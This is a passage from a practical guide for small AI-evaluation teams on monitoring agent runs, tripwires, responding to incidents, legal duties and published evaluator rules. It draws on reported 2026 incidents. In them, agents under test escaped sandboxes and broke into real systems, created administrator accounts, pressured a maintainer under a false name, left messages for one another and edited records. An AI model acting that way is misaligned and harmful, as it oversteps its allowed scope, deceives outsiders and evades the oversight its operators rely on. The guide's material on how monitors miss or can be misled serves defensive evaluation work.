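| 28 July | AISI | Data leaving through Tor | Three days after the activity began |
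| August | Anthropic | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | About seven months after the incident |

General security tools produced most of the early signals. AISI acknowledges that it had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation, and that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. AISI's alert went off because an agent used Tor, which is rare on a research network. An agent that used only ordinary web connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

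OpenAI's alert of 27 June came almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the mirror as a message board, but let the evaluation continue. Better detection would not have helped much at that point, because the staff already had the alert and misjudged its importance.

Anthropic's transcripts contained evidence of three incidents that it had missed. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the runs finished. A sample is very unlikely to include an event that happens a few times in 100,000 runs. When Anthropic looked at all the runs it thought could have reached the internet, it found the incidents within a day.

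That search still missed a set of transcripts, because Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant ones and the agent overlooked some that also had internet access. Staff came across them while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then ran a much broader scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents again.

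A two-stage scan makes such a search affordable, but the second stage can't recover anything the first discards. The scan will also miss any incident in a transcript that was left out of it. To rule this out, the group's launch script lists every run it starts, and on Monday the group checks that each run has a transcript, including the runs that crashed.

### Why most alarms can be false

When bad runs are as rare as Irregular reports, at fewer than 1 in 10,000, even an accurate monitor mostly produces false alarms.

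Suppose an organization carries out 10,000 runs and one of them goes badly wrong. The error rates here are assumed, not measured:

| | Model-based monitor | Network tripwire |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of catching the bad run | 95% | 95% |
| Assumed share of good runs wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected false alarms among 9,999 good runs | About 100 | About 1 |
| Chance that a flag is real | 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100), or about 0.9% | 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1), or about 49% |

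Someone who relies on the model-based monitor has to read about 100 long transcripts to find one bad run, and may well stop reading carefully before reaching it. About half of the tripwire's flags are real, so each one deserves immediate attention.

A tripwire is precise only if the event it detects almost never happens in a normal run. Contact with an outside address has few innocent explanations in a sealed sandbox, but a tripwire for it goes off constantly if agents may browse the web. Closing the network therefore makes monitoring easier as well as blocking outside connections.

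Bad runs can be more common. In AISI's evaluation, agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs. With the same assumed error rates, the model-based monitor would correctly flag nine or ten of those and wrongly flag about one good run, so roughly 90% of its flags would be correct. A team needs some idea of how often its agents misbehave to judge how likely a flag is to be correct, which is another reason to read the pilot transcripts.

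The size of the batch matters too. Over the group's 500 runs, a 1% false-alarm rate means about five extra transcripts to read, which is little extra work.

The group has to check whether a monitor's error rate is per action or per run, since monitors often judge one action at a time. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of actions and its errors are independent, it will flag about 63% of harmless runs with 100 actions each. A rule that stops a run at the first flag would then end most of those runs.

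False alarms are a worse problem in hacking tests. According to Irregular, existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag most of a model's legitimate offensive actions. Irregular argues that a monitor needs to account for the design of the particular evaluation.

### Rules, models and human readers

A rule-based tripwire checks for a fixed event, such as a connection to an unapproved address. It costs almost nothing to run and responds the same way every time, whatever the agent writes. It misses anything nobody anticipated, and it can't interpret what a message means. In AISI's test, a rule could have detected traffic to GitHub, but that traffic was permitted. Recognizing that an agent was pressuring a maintainer under a false name would have required reading the messages.

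A model-based monitor is a language model that reads the agent's activity and compares it with the scope. It can detect deception or attempts to find the answers, and it doesn't need a separate rule for each method. It also costs money, needs its own testing and makes less predictable mistakes than rules do. The agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it.

Rule-based and model-based monitors can both run before an action, during the run or afterwards. Anthropic's new classifier for its internal evaluations checks for attempts to escape the sandbox or unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic asks its cyber evaluation partners to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity continuously, with a rule-based or model-based monitor that knows the scope of the exercise. A review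 after the run is cheaper and doesn't slow the agent, but it can't prevent harm in that run.

Human readers are best at noticing that a task makes no sense or that an agent has solved it in a way that shouldn't count, but they are slow. NeuralTrust reports that AISI researchers manually reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run. AISI says its review combined automated scanning with expert reading. Irregular calls manual review insufficient but necessary.

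Automation doesn't remove the cost of reading transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits over six days, mostly to investigate about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI provided the credits for free. Their automated search for altered records still missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had started the message board.

The group's transcripts are much shorter. If each takes 15 minutes to read, all 500 would take 125 hours, or about three weeks of one person's work. The group can read a sample and have a model read the rest.

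### How the developers' monitors would have performed

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents, and OpenAI made similar tests on the Hugging Face attack:

| Monitor | What it does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new blocking monitors | Stop attempts to escape a sandbox | Catch the behavior "reliably"; no rate given |
| Anthropic's cyber classifiers | Block hacking by users of released models | Would have blocked all three incidents; flagged over 40% of turns in each |
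| Claude Code's auto mode | Checks proposed actions that no rule already allows and denies dangerous ones | Would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's |
| Anthropic's offline monitor | Reads transcripts after the run | Would have caught Opus 4.7 and the research model, but probably not Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI's current reasoning monitors | Examine reasoning and tool use, and page staff | Would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach |
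| OpenAI's auto-review | Has another model check actions that need extra permissions | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |

Anthropic doesn't use the cyber classifiers in hacking tests, though they look like the best choice, because they flag too much. The classifiers flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. The four-person group doesn't have this problem because its tasks involve no hacking.

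Auto mode denies an action, explains why and lets the agent continue. In Anthropic's limited experiments, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a denial, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar. Anthropic still thinks auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5, partly because it brings in the user after three denials in a row. A small team with nobody at the screen should set the run to end when an action is denied.

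The offline monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. With the research model, though, Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written in its reasoning about the harm it had caused. A team that uses a model-based monitor should therefore run it twice on each transcript, with and without the reasoning, and read every transcript that either pass flags. At the assumed 1% error rate, the second pass adds at most about five false alarms over the group's 500 runs.

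All these results come from developers testing their own monitors on incidents they already knew about. Anthropic built its blocking monitors after its July disclosure, so it could design them with those cases in mind. Neither company published how often its monitors flag harmless evaluation runs, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above with real figures. But OpenAI's result suggests that much of its problem was coverage. It had used reasoning monitors for some time, but mainly on its internal coding agents rather than on research workloads such as ExploitGym.

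OpenAI is now extending this monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It is also adding a common baseline of records for identity, network and infrastructure changes, along with sensors on individual machines. Its goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

### Watching a weekend batch with four people

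The group has nobody on call overnight, so its tripwires have to stop a run before anyone investigates. OpenAI is working on a similar system that would end evaluations automatically if staff don't respond to an alert. The group can be stricter, since a false alarm only delays a batch.

The spare laptop that copies the records can also check them. The group gives it a cloud credential that lets it only read the account's logs and stop the rented machine. The harness handles events within a single run.

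| Event that should never happen | Where it appears | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| The rented machine tries to contact anything except the model API, the name server and the time server | Cloud connection log | Laptop stops the machine |
| Someone logs in from an unknown address, or a container appears that Inspect did not start | Login and Docker logs | Laptop stops the machine |
| Anything changes in the cloud account | Cloud account log | Laptop stops the machine |
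| The model key has been used for noticeably more than the harness recorded | Developer's usage figures | Laptop stops the machine |
| A marker from the hidden tests appears in a tool output | Tool output | Harness ends the run |
| A sandbox stops responding | Harness | Harness ends the run and starts no more |

The group also uses the canary password from its credential list alongside these. If the laptop loses power or its connection, nobody is watching, so a short script on the rented machine ends the batch if the laptop has not logged in for 15 minutes.

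Connection logs can arrive several minutes late, so the group still needs the firewall to block connections. The group also switches off automatic software updates for the weekend, because they would set off the connection tripwire. Before the batch, it triggers every tripwire on purpose, because one that has never gone off may be broken. For example, someone tries to open a website from the rented machine and times how long the laptop takes to stop the machine.

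Limits on time and tokens come next. Inspect can apply them to every run:

```bash
inspect eval benchmark.py --epochs 1 --max-samples 10 \
  --time-limit 5400 --token-limit 3000000
```

This command makes one attempt at each task, with ten runs at a time, and ends any run after 90 minutes or three million tokens. These numbers are examples, and the group should base its own on the pilot, perhaps doubling what the longest honest successful run used. It should publish the limits with the score, since a tight limit can end a run that would have succeeded. The spending cap on the API key already limits the cost of the whole batch.

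Time limits also reduce the chance of an incident. Irregular's incidents usually came late in a run, and the timeline of AISI's worst run covers 34.5 hours. But Mythos 5 reached the internet early in its PyPI run, so a time limit can't replace a closed network.

The group should also split the batch so that it can act on what it reads. It makes one attempt at each task on Friday night, two more on Saturday and the last two on Sunday. If a typical run takes half an hour, 200 runs finish in about ten hours. Each morning, before starting the next part, one person spends about two hours reading eight transcripts, then reads those of any runs that a monitor flagged or a tripwire ended.

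If one run in 100 is bad, eight transcripts chosen at random have an 8% chance of including it. The reviewer therefore reads four chosen at random, to learn what normal runs look like, and the four longest, because agents are more likely to have had trouble in those. If two of the eight contain the same unexpected behavior, the group stops and searches all the transcripts for it.

A model-based monitor can read every finished transcript overnight. The group gives it the scope statement and asks it to quote the action behind each flag, so that a person can check the flag quickly. Ideally, the monitor is a different model from the one under test, because it may then share fewer of that model's blind spots. The group first tries the monitor on the ten pilot transcripts and on a few copies with an out-of-scope action added by hand. If it misses the added actions or flags most of the ordinary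 runs, its instructions need more work.

This arrangement is enough for coding tasks in a sealed sandbox with the model's classifiers on. Runs that involve hacking tasks, live internet access or a model without its usual filters should take place only while someone who can stop them is watching, because minutes can matter and an agent may do harm without triggering any rule. The launch script can enforce this by requiring that person's name and a finishing time, and ending every run at that time.

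## What should a team do when an agent crosses a boundary?

The four-person group's tripwires can stop the rented machine while everyone is asleep, but people have to work out whether an agent reached a stranger's system and, if so, call the system's owner. In the 2026 incidents, people did this at very different speeds.

### After the first signal

| Organization | First signal | What staff stopped, and when | Whom they told |
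|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 28 July: alert about data leaving a test system | All related runs, within about an hour | GitHub, before AISI published its report on 4 August |
| Anthropic | 23 July: old transcripts that suggested internet access | All cyber evaluations, the same day | Irregular and the affected organizations, 27 July |
| OpenAI | About 26 May: a team saw forbidden internet access | No stop reported | Nobody outside, as far as is known |
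| OpenAI | 27 June: alert about a program probing network ports | Nothing; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Nobody outside, as far as is known |
| OpenAI | 5 July: alert after the package mirror failed | The mirror, the same day; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July | The mirror's developer, 6 July |
| OpenAI | 19 July, 12:03 UTC: alert about unusual identity requests | ExploitGym runs, from 17:37 UTC | Hugging Face, 20 July |

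Five and a half hours passed between OpenAI's last alert and when it stopped the first run. In that time, agents read the company's stored secrets, took over the machine that hosted the mirror and created a new administrator account. One agent captured the flag for its task at 17:34, three minutes before responders began ending the runs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. AISI's alert concerned Tor traffic, which has few innocent explanations on a research network, whereas probing ports is normal in a hacking test. AISI's one-hour figure also excludes the three days before the alert. Anthropic was reading old transcripts, so it had no attack in progress to interrupt.

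Still, Anthropic stopped every cyber evaluation when it had found only transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet. It confirmed the three incidents the next day. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board but let the evaluation continue.

### One person to stop, two to restart

OpenAI now expects staff who receive an urgent alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to prove harm first. This rule would probably have changed the June decision. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of events that require escalation, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorized coordination between runs. It plans to decide in advance who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

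The group has almost no reason to be careful with such rules. It has ten runs in progress at about 80 cents each, so a needless stop wastes at most $8 and a few hours. A large developer has some reason to be careful, because a false alarm could interrupt thousands of runs shortly before a release.

Before the batch, the group agrees on this list:

| What someone notices | What stops |
|---|---|
| Any sign that an agent reached a system, account or person outside the test | Everything |
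| A complaint from an outsider about the group's machine | Everything |
| An agent outside its container, or holding a real credential | Everything |
| Agents leaving messages or files for one another | Everything |
| Something strange that nobody can explain within 30 minutes | Everything |
| An agent reads the hidden tests, or tries to open a connection and fails | That run; everything, if a second run does the same |

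Any of the four people may stop everything without asking the others. Restarting takes two people, because the person who most wants the results soon is a poor judge of whether it is safe to continue.

Each team member also needs to be able to stop the machine, which in practice means having a login on their own phone. If only one person has the cloud password, nobody else can stop the batch while that person is on a plane. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organizations to limit what agents can access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

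### The first hour

When an agent crosses a boundary, a team can mostly follow ordinary incident-response practice. The 2025 edition of NIST's incident-response guide, Special Publication 800-61, covers preparation, then detection, response and recovery, and recommends using lessons from each incident to improve preparation. The NCSC's guide for small businesses has five steps: prepare, identify what is happening, resolve it, report it and learn from it.

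Both guides mainly address organizations that are victims of an attack. When an evaluation goes wrong, the organization may instead be the source of one. It then has to warn outsiders much earlier than a victim would, because they may not know that anything has happened.

The group's first action is to stop the rented machine from the cloud account. This ends every run and cuts the network at the same moment. It also erases the machine's memory, which a forensic specialist would want to copy first, but four people without that training should accept the loss. Three details matter here:

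- The button to press is "stop". On Amazon's cloud, "terminate" normally deletes the main disk as well.
- Ending the runs through Inspect usually removes their containers, along with anything the agents left in them. Stopping the whole machine usually leaves the containers' files on the disk.
- A stopped machine may lose its public internet address. The group should write the address down before the batch, because a victim will need it to search their own logs.

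Someone then sets the cloud firewall to block all traffic, in case anyone restarts the machine by mistake. The group also checks whether the same setup is running anywhere else, such as on a member's laptop. OpenAI had reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still in use.

Next, the group copies the evidence before it deletes or repairs anything. It takes a snapshot of the disk and exports the cloud account's logs, the firewall's connection records and the developer's usage figures for the API key. The original machine stays off, because a program the agent left behind could restart with it. The group reads the files by attaching a copy of the disk to a new machine with no network access.

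OpenAI's investigation depended on this kind of evidence. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had been using. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's mirror. If the responders had deleted the files, the two companies might have taken longer to discover that they were investigating the same attack.

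The team should also copy public pages quickly, because an agent may edit them, as one did at AISI. The US law firm Lowenstein Sandler therefore recommends keeping independent logs that the agent can't change.

While one member copies the disk, another cancels the model API key and every other credential that was on the machine, in case an agent has already sent them elsewhere. If the transcripts contain a stranger's password, nobody on the team should test it, since that would be another unauthorized login. The team should instead tell the owner, who can test it.

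The group then looks for anything the agents left outside: accounts, uploaded packages, posts, emails and programs on other people's servers. It can search the transcripts for sign-up pages, email addresses and upload commands. At OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 message-board repositories, all on OpenAI's own mirror. Leftovers on public sites can cause further trouble. At AISI, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had set up.

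The team should take down anything dangerous, such as a malicious package, as soon as someone has saved a copy. For everything else, it is better to ask the platform to suspend the account and keep its records. The team should never enter a victim's system, even to check or undo the damage.

### Whom to tell, and how soon

The team should notify victims first, because they may need to change passwords or take a system offline. Anthropic confirmed its three incidents on a Friday and notified the organizations on Monday. The incidents were already about three months old, so the weekend may have made little difference, but a small team could easily find a break-in that is only hours old. The team should send a first warning the same day, even if it has not yet worked out exactly what the agent did.

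Reaching the right person can be difficult. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it was still trying to reach one of the three. Many sites publish a security contact in a file called `security.txt`. If a site doesn't have one, the group can try phoning, then contacting the company that hosts the site, and then the national cyber-response team.

An unexpected message about a break-in looks like a scam, so it should contain no links or attachments, and it should give the recipient a way to check who sent it:

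```text
Subject: Our software may have accessed shop.example.com

We are a research group that tests AI systems. On Sunday 13 December 2026, between 02:10 and 02:40 UTC, a system we were testing appears to have logged in to shop.example.com from the address 203.0.113.7. We stopped it at 02:41 UTC.

It used the account "backup" and may have read your customer list.
Please change that account's password and check your logs for our
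address.

Our records may contain some of your data. We have encrypted the records and limited who can read them. We would like to agree with you on what happens to them.

We are still investigating and will write again tomorrow. You can reach
us at any hour on the telephone number listed on our website.
```

A lawyer might prefer to delay the message because it admits to something. The group can reduce this conflict by asking a lawyer to approve the wording before the first batch of evaluations, so that after an incident it only has to fill in the facts.

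Platforms can do things that the group can't. GitHub worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left and to notify the users it had contacted. The group should also tell its cloud provider early, because complaints about the rented machine will reach the provider anyway. If the provider closes the account without warning, the group could lose its evidence.

The group should tell the model's developer promptly, because the developer may know of similar cases and other people may be running the same test. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. AISI told OpenAI about its incident on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before publication. Neither delay is known to have caused harm, but a developer can't warn other evaluators about a problem until it knows about it. OpenAI said in August that it would set clearer expectations with outside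 testers about when to stop and whom to notify. Until ordinary API customers have such rules, the group should find the developer's security contact before running the batch.

AISI also briefed the NCSC on the day of the alert, as Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports. A small team can't expect the same attention, but many national cyber agencies accept reports from anyone. The victim may also go to law enforcement, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

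### Searching, repairing and restarting

After one bad run, the group looks for others by searching every transcript from the batch and the pilot for the same addresses, account names and commands. It then does the same for any earlier project that used the same configuration. If the fault came from a benchmark that other people use, the group tells the benchmark's maintainers, since the fault probably affects those people too.

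The repair has to address both the route the agent used and whatever made that route possible. OpenAI's repairs in early July closed one route, but the rebuilt mirror still connected the sandboxes to the internet. Agents got out of the sandboxes again the day after evaluations resumed.

The group therefore restarts only when it can answer yes to all of these questions:

1. Can it explain how the agent crossed the boundary, and reproduce the failure safely with the old settings?
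2. Does the same attempt fail with the new settings?
3. Has it repeated all the checks from before the first run, including the pilot?
4. Has it warned everyone affected and cancelled every exposed credential?
5. Do two members agree, after one of them has argued the case against restarting?

If the group can't explain what happened, it should not resume with the same setup. A smaller sample is a minor loss for a coding benchmark, and the group can still publish the results of the completed runs if it has read enough of them to trust the scores and states how many runs it lost.

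After July, Anthropic also made restarting conditional on changes. It paused its internal cyber evaluations briefly and its partners' tests of unreleased models for longer. It resumed the internal evaluations with a new blocking monitor and stronger isolation for the riskiest sandboxes, and the external tests once it had a set of required practices for partners.

### What the law requires

An agent can't be prosecuted or sued, so any legal responsibility falls on the people and organizations behind it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's bulletin, *Regulatory Outlook*, summarizes guidance that a human remains accountable for an agent's actions and their consequences. The details vary by country, and the 2026 incidents have tested very few of them.

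Criminal liability under computer-misuse laws generally depends on what a person knew or intended. The main offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorized, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly covers intentional access. A team whose agent breaks into a system by accident may therefore have committed no crime. Its legal position gets much worse if someone notices the break-in and lets the run continue, which is another reason to set a low threshold for stopping a run. Victims may be able to sue for their losses without proving a crime.

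Lowenstein Sandler considers the US act and state trespass laws potentially relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. It argues that whether the agent understood its targets were real could affect how investigators judge the operator's supervision, but would not by itself settle the question of intent. In August it was still unclear whether any authority had opened an investigation, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

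Data-protection law can apply even to an accident. In the UK and the EU, an organization responsible for personal data must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This duty will usually fall on the victim, who may not know about the breach until the group tells them. The group may have duties of its own if its transcripts contain copied personal data. It can't keep that data indefinitely, but it shouldn't delete it immediately because the victim may need it to find out who was affected. US states have their own breach laws, with varying deadlines.

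Contracts may matter sooner than any of these laws. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate legal problem when an agent breaks a platform's rules. GitHub confirmed that AISI's agent had broken its terms. The group's agreements with its cloud provider, the model's developer, and any funder or insurer may also set deadlines for reporting an incident, and an insurer may refuse to pay if the report is late. Someone should copy those deadlines into the response plan.

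California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require incident reports, but only from companies that build the most powerful AI models. SB 53 allows 15 days and RAISE, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The laws define those companies by measures such as the computing power used in training or annual revenue, and RAISE applies above $500 million in revenue. Neither law covers a group like this one, which trains no model and earns almost nothing, but the group's warning may still help the developer decide whether it has something to report.

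### Telling the public

Disclosing an incident publicly can help other organizations find their own. OpenAI's first statement prompted Anthropic to begin searching its transcripts two days later. Without that statement, the break-ins in Irregular's environment might have gone unnoticed for longer.

A quick disclosure may need correcting, though. Anthropic published its first account six days after confirming the incidents, and later had to revise the number of incidents, the earliest date and its claim about what the models had believed. Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly limited the first analysis.

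The claim about belief was avoidable even at that speed. As The Record noted in its coverage of the July post, Anthropic had reconstructed the break-ins from transcripts that included the models' own commentary, which its own research had found unreliable. A team can publish early and avoid this mistake by reporting only what it observed. For example, it can report that the agent wrote that the site was simulated without claiming that the agent believed it, because a longer investigation could overturn the claim about belief but not the record of what the agent wrote.

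Anthropic did make its account easier to correct. It promised updates, explained why it had changed its mind, and released the transcript of the PyPI run so that others could check its interpretation.

Irregular's post drew the opposite complaint from Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." The post contains no total number of incidents, only phrases such as "a handful". Woodward also objected that Irregular treated the cases as one because they shared a cause, and that it named nobody responsible for the repairs and set no dates for them.

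Irregular had reasons for some of this. It says that it waited until its customers had made their own statements, that they had already published the main facts, and that its audit was still going on. It also argues that organizations should share transcripts only under rules agreed in advance. A contractor that tests unreleased models probably can't publish its customers' records at will. But confidentiality doesn't explain the missing total, because a number wouldn't have exposed any customer's secrets. The Record was too harsh in one respect, reporting that Irregular had not said whether anyone had notified the third parties. Irregular's post says they were notified, but gives no dates.

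A small team working for a client could end up in the same position. It should agree before the evaluation that it may warn victims without the client's permission, and that it may later publish a basic set of facts:

- how many runs it made, and how many went out of scope;
- the model, the prompt and the network access that the team measured;
- the times of the first out-of-scope action, the first signal, the stop and the first warning to victims;
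- what the team has changed, who is responsible for the changes, and what it still doesn't know.

The report should leave out working credentials, attack steps that others could repeat, and the names of victims who haven't agreed to be named. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all asked METR for an outside review. A group of four could ask another evaluation team to read the relevant transcripts and publish its own short comment.

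### A one-page plan

The group prints this page and keeps a copy on every member's phone, because no one can read it if the only copy is on the machine that someone has just stopped.

```text
IF IN DOUBT, STOP. You don't need permission or proof.

In the first 10 minutes, whoever notices that an agent has crossed a boundary should stop the rented machine from the cloud account, but must not terminate it. They should then set the cloud firewall to block everything and call the other three team members until one answers. Finally, they should start a log of who did what and what they saw, with times in UTC.

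In the first hour, at least two people should copy the disk and export the cloud, network and API usage logs, then cancel the model key and every credential on the list. Next, they should save copies of any public pages the agent created or changed, then search the transcripts for outside systems, accounts and people.

On the same day, even on a weekend, the team should warn victims using the approved message. It should then tell the platforms, the model developer and the cloud provider. Finally, it should call the lawyer and check the deadlines for notifying regulators, the insurer and the funder.

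Before any restart, the team should search all earlier runs that used the same setup. It should then find the cause of the crossing, repair it and repeat every check. Two people should sign the decision to restart.

NEVER test a stranger's password, enter a victim's system, or delete
anything before copying it.

Machine name and public address: ________
Cloud provider: ________      Model developer: ________
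Lawyer: ________              National cyber agency: ________
```

### A one-hour rehearsal

The group rehearses on Friday, right after the pilot, when it has real transcripts to work with. Members draw lots to decide who receives the first message, a complaint from an online shop that the group's machine has been logging in to its site since midnight.

| Minutes | What happens | How the group knows it worked |
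|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The chosen member stops the machine from a phone, blocks the firewall and calls the others | The machine is off, and nobody had to ask for a password |
| 10–25 | One member copies the disk, another cancels the pilot's API key and a third keeps the log | The copy opens on another machine, and a test call with the old key fails |
| 25–40 | Two members reconstruct one pilot run from the records alone | They can answer the questions below |
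| 25–40 | The other two find the shop's security contact and fill in the warning | A friend outside the group understands the message |
| 40–60 | All four list what went wrong and decide whether they would restart | Every fault has a person and a deadline |

These questions come from a test that Lowenstein Sandler recommends to companies that use agents. What instructions and limits did the agent have? Which model and settings did it run with? Which tools and credentials did it use, and which outside systems or people did it contact? Which actions needed approval? Which records could someone have altered, and which will still exist in 90 days?

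The group may be unable to answer the last question, because its cloud provider might delete account logs around then. Afterwards, the group creates a new API key, records the machine's new public address and reruns the connection checks. If the chosen member couldn't stop the machine within ten minutes, the group delays the batch until that member can.

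## What do published rules ask of evaluators, and can a small team meet them?

Most of the group's preparations are voluntary. The most detailed published requirements come from one developer, Anthropic, and cover tests the group isn't running.

### Whom Anthropic's practices bind

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published practices for outside evaluators. It has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them, and it follows them itself. The practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agent. Customers who use models with the safeguards on are exempt. The four-person group would therefore be exempt even if its model came from Anthropic.

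The requirements are less clear for a partner that tests an unreleased model on something other than hacking, because Anthropic doesn't explain which practices still apply when they don't apply "in full". Such a partner should ask Anthropic for an answer in writing.

Nearly every practice is worded with "should", but partners have to commit to the practices, so they probably work as conditions of access. Anthropic uses "ideally" only for the length of the supervised escape test and for the second sandbox around it. The test itself has the same standing as the other practices.

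Anthropic describes no audit or penalty, so outsiders can't tell how it checks compliance. It also sets no deadline for reporting incidents and no period for keeping logs, which is surprising because it found its own incidents in months-old transcripts. The exemptions may shrink, since Anthropic plans to extend the guidance beyond evaluations.

### What the other documents cover

Organizations outside AISI don't have to follow its guidance. AISI's free plugins come with a sandboxing protocol that helps a team match isolation to the risk of each evaluation. A senior owner and a technical lead decide case by case. In a group of four, one person could easily hold both roles, so a second member should approve the choice of isolation. AISI's Engineering Playbook covers the wider infrastructure in five layers: Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale. AISI wrote it for groups of any size, including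 single researchers, and a team can adopt one layer without the rest.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, approached the subject from the developer's side in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and was supported by Google. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access to a model contributes to risks such as theft of the model. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The four-person group can only send ordinary queries, which are rated high only for bypassing the model's safety training. Permission to change the model's internals carries the most risk overall.

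The matrix fits agentic evaluations poorly. For access to tools and outside connections, it rates only two risks: hidden instructions in material the model reads, and access that continues after it should have ended. It marks stolen credentials as not applicable, although another table in the same paper lists them as a risk of this kind of access, and OpenAI's agents used them in July.

Hurel and colleagues published in May, before the incidents, and deliberately focused on human attackers and human error. Their controls mainly protect the developer's model from people who gain access through an evaluator, while Anthropic's practices mainly protect third parties from the model, so a team with confidential access needs both.

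| Control | Anthropic's practices | AISI's announcements of its toolkit and Playbook | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated sandbox | Yes, hardened | Yes, with strength matched to risk | Only for the developer's weights and for fine-tuning |
| Closed network | By default; exceptions agreed with Anthropic | Matched to risk | Only to prevent copying of the model |
| Protection of keys | Keys stay outside the environment | A layer that manages and audits model calls | Strong login checks; automatic expiry |
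| Network check before every evaluation | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Supervised escape attempt | Yes | Not mentioned as a routine check | Not mentioned |
| Solvable tasks | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Scope in the prompt | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; limits the evaluator's access instead |
| Monitoring that can end a run | Yes | Not mentioned | Session review and anomaly monitoring |
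| Keeping records | No period given | Detailed logs; no period given | Secure storage; destruction of data |
| Notice of incidents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, by contract; deadline left open |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a best-practice guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The guide does not cover agentic evaluations, and it refers readers to other documents for sandbox configuration, including NIST's AI 800-2. The NCSC's August advice on agents is sound, but much less specific than Anthropic's list.

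Irregular does not appear to have published its promised white paper by early December 2026. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

On 12 October, AISI set out the technical practices it considers most urgent for developers of leading models and how it will work with industry to develop those practices. Australia's government cyber security site has published *Securing AI testing environments*, apparently in November. An evaluator should compare its own set-up with that document before its next batch of evaluations.

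A team that meets every written requirement still can't assume that its sandbox is secure. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI moved its research models into offline environments and then had its strongest models attack those environments. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

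### Staff days and dollars

Anthropic gives no estimate of what its practices cost. The figures here are rough assumptions for the four-person group, if it followed the practices voluntarily and ran one batch a month:

| Work | Staff days, first batch | Staff days, each later batch |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account, machine, gVisor and firewall | 1 | 0.25 |
| Images and settings for 100 tasks | 3 | 0 |
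| Scope statement and `stop_task` tool | 0.5 | 0 |
| Checks of the network, secrets and tasks, with repairs | 2 | 0.5 |
| Supervised escape attempt, with two people | 1 | 1 |
| Logs, tripwires and model-based monitor | 2 | 0.25 |
| Pilot | 1 | 1 |
| Reading transcripts during and after the batch | 1 | 1 |
| Response plan and rehearsal | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12.5 | 4 |

The group has only two staff days in one free Friday afternoon, so it has to do most of this work in the week or two before. More than half of the first total goes to images, task checks, the pilot and reading transcripts, which the group needs anyway for a trustworthy score.

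These estimates also depend on free software. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, dropped its own evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. AISI quotes Apollo's explanation that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves".

The cash costs are much lower. The rates in this table are also round-number assumptions, which the group should replace with current list prices. A typical run takes half an hour.

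| Item | Assumed rate | Own rented machine | Managed sandbox service |
|---|---|---|---|
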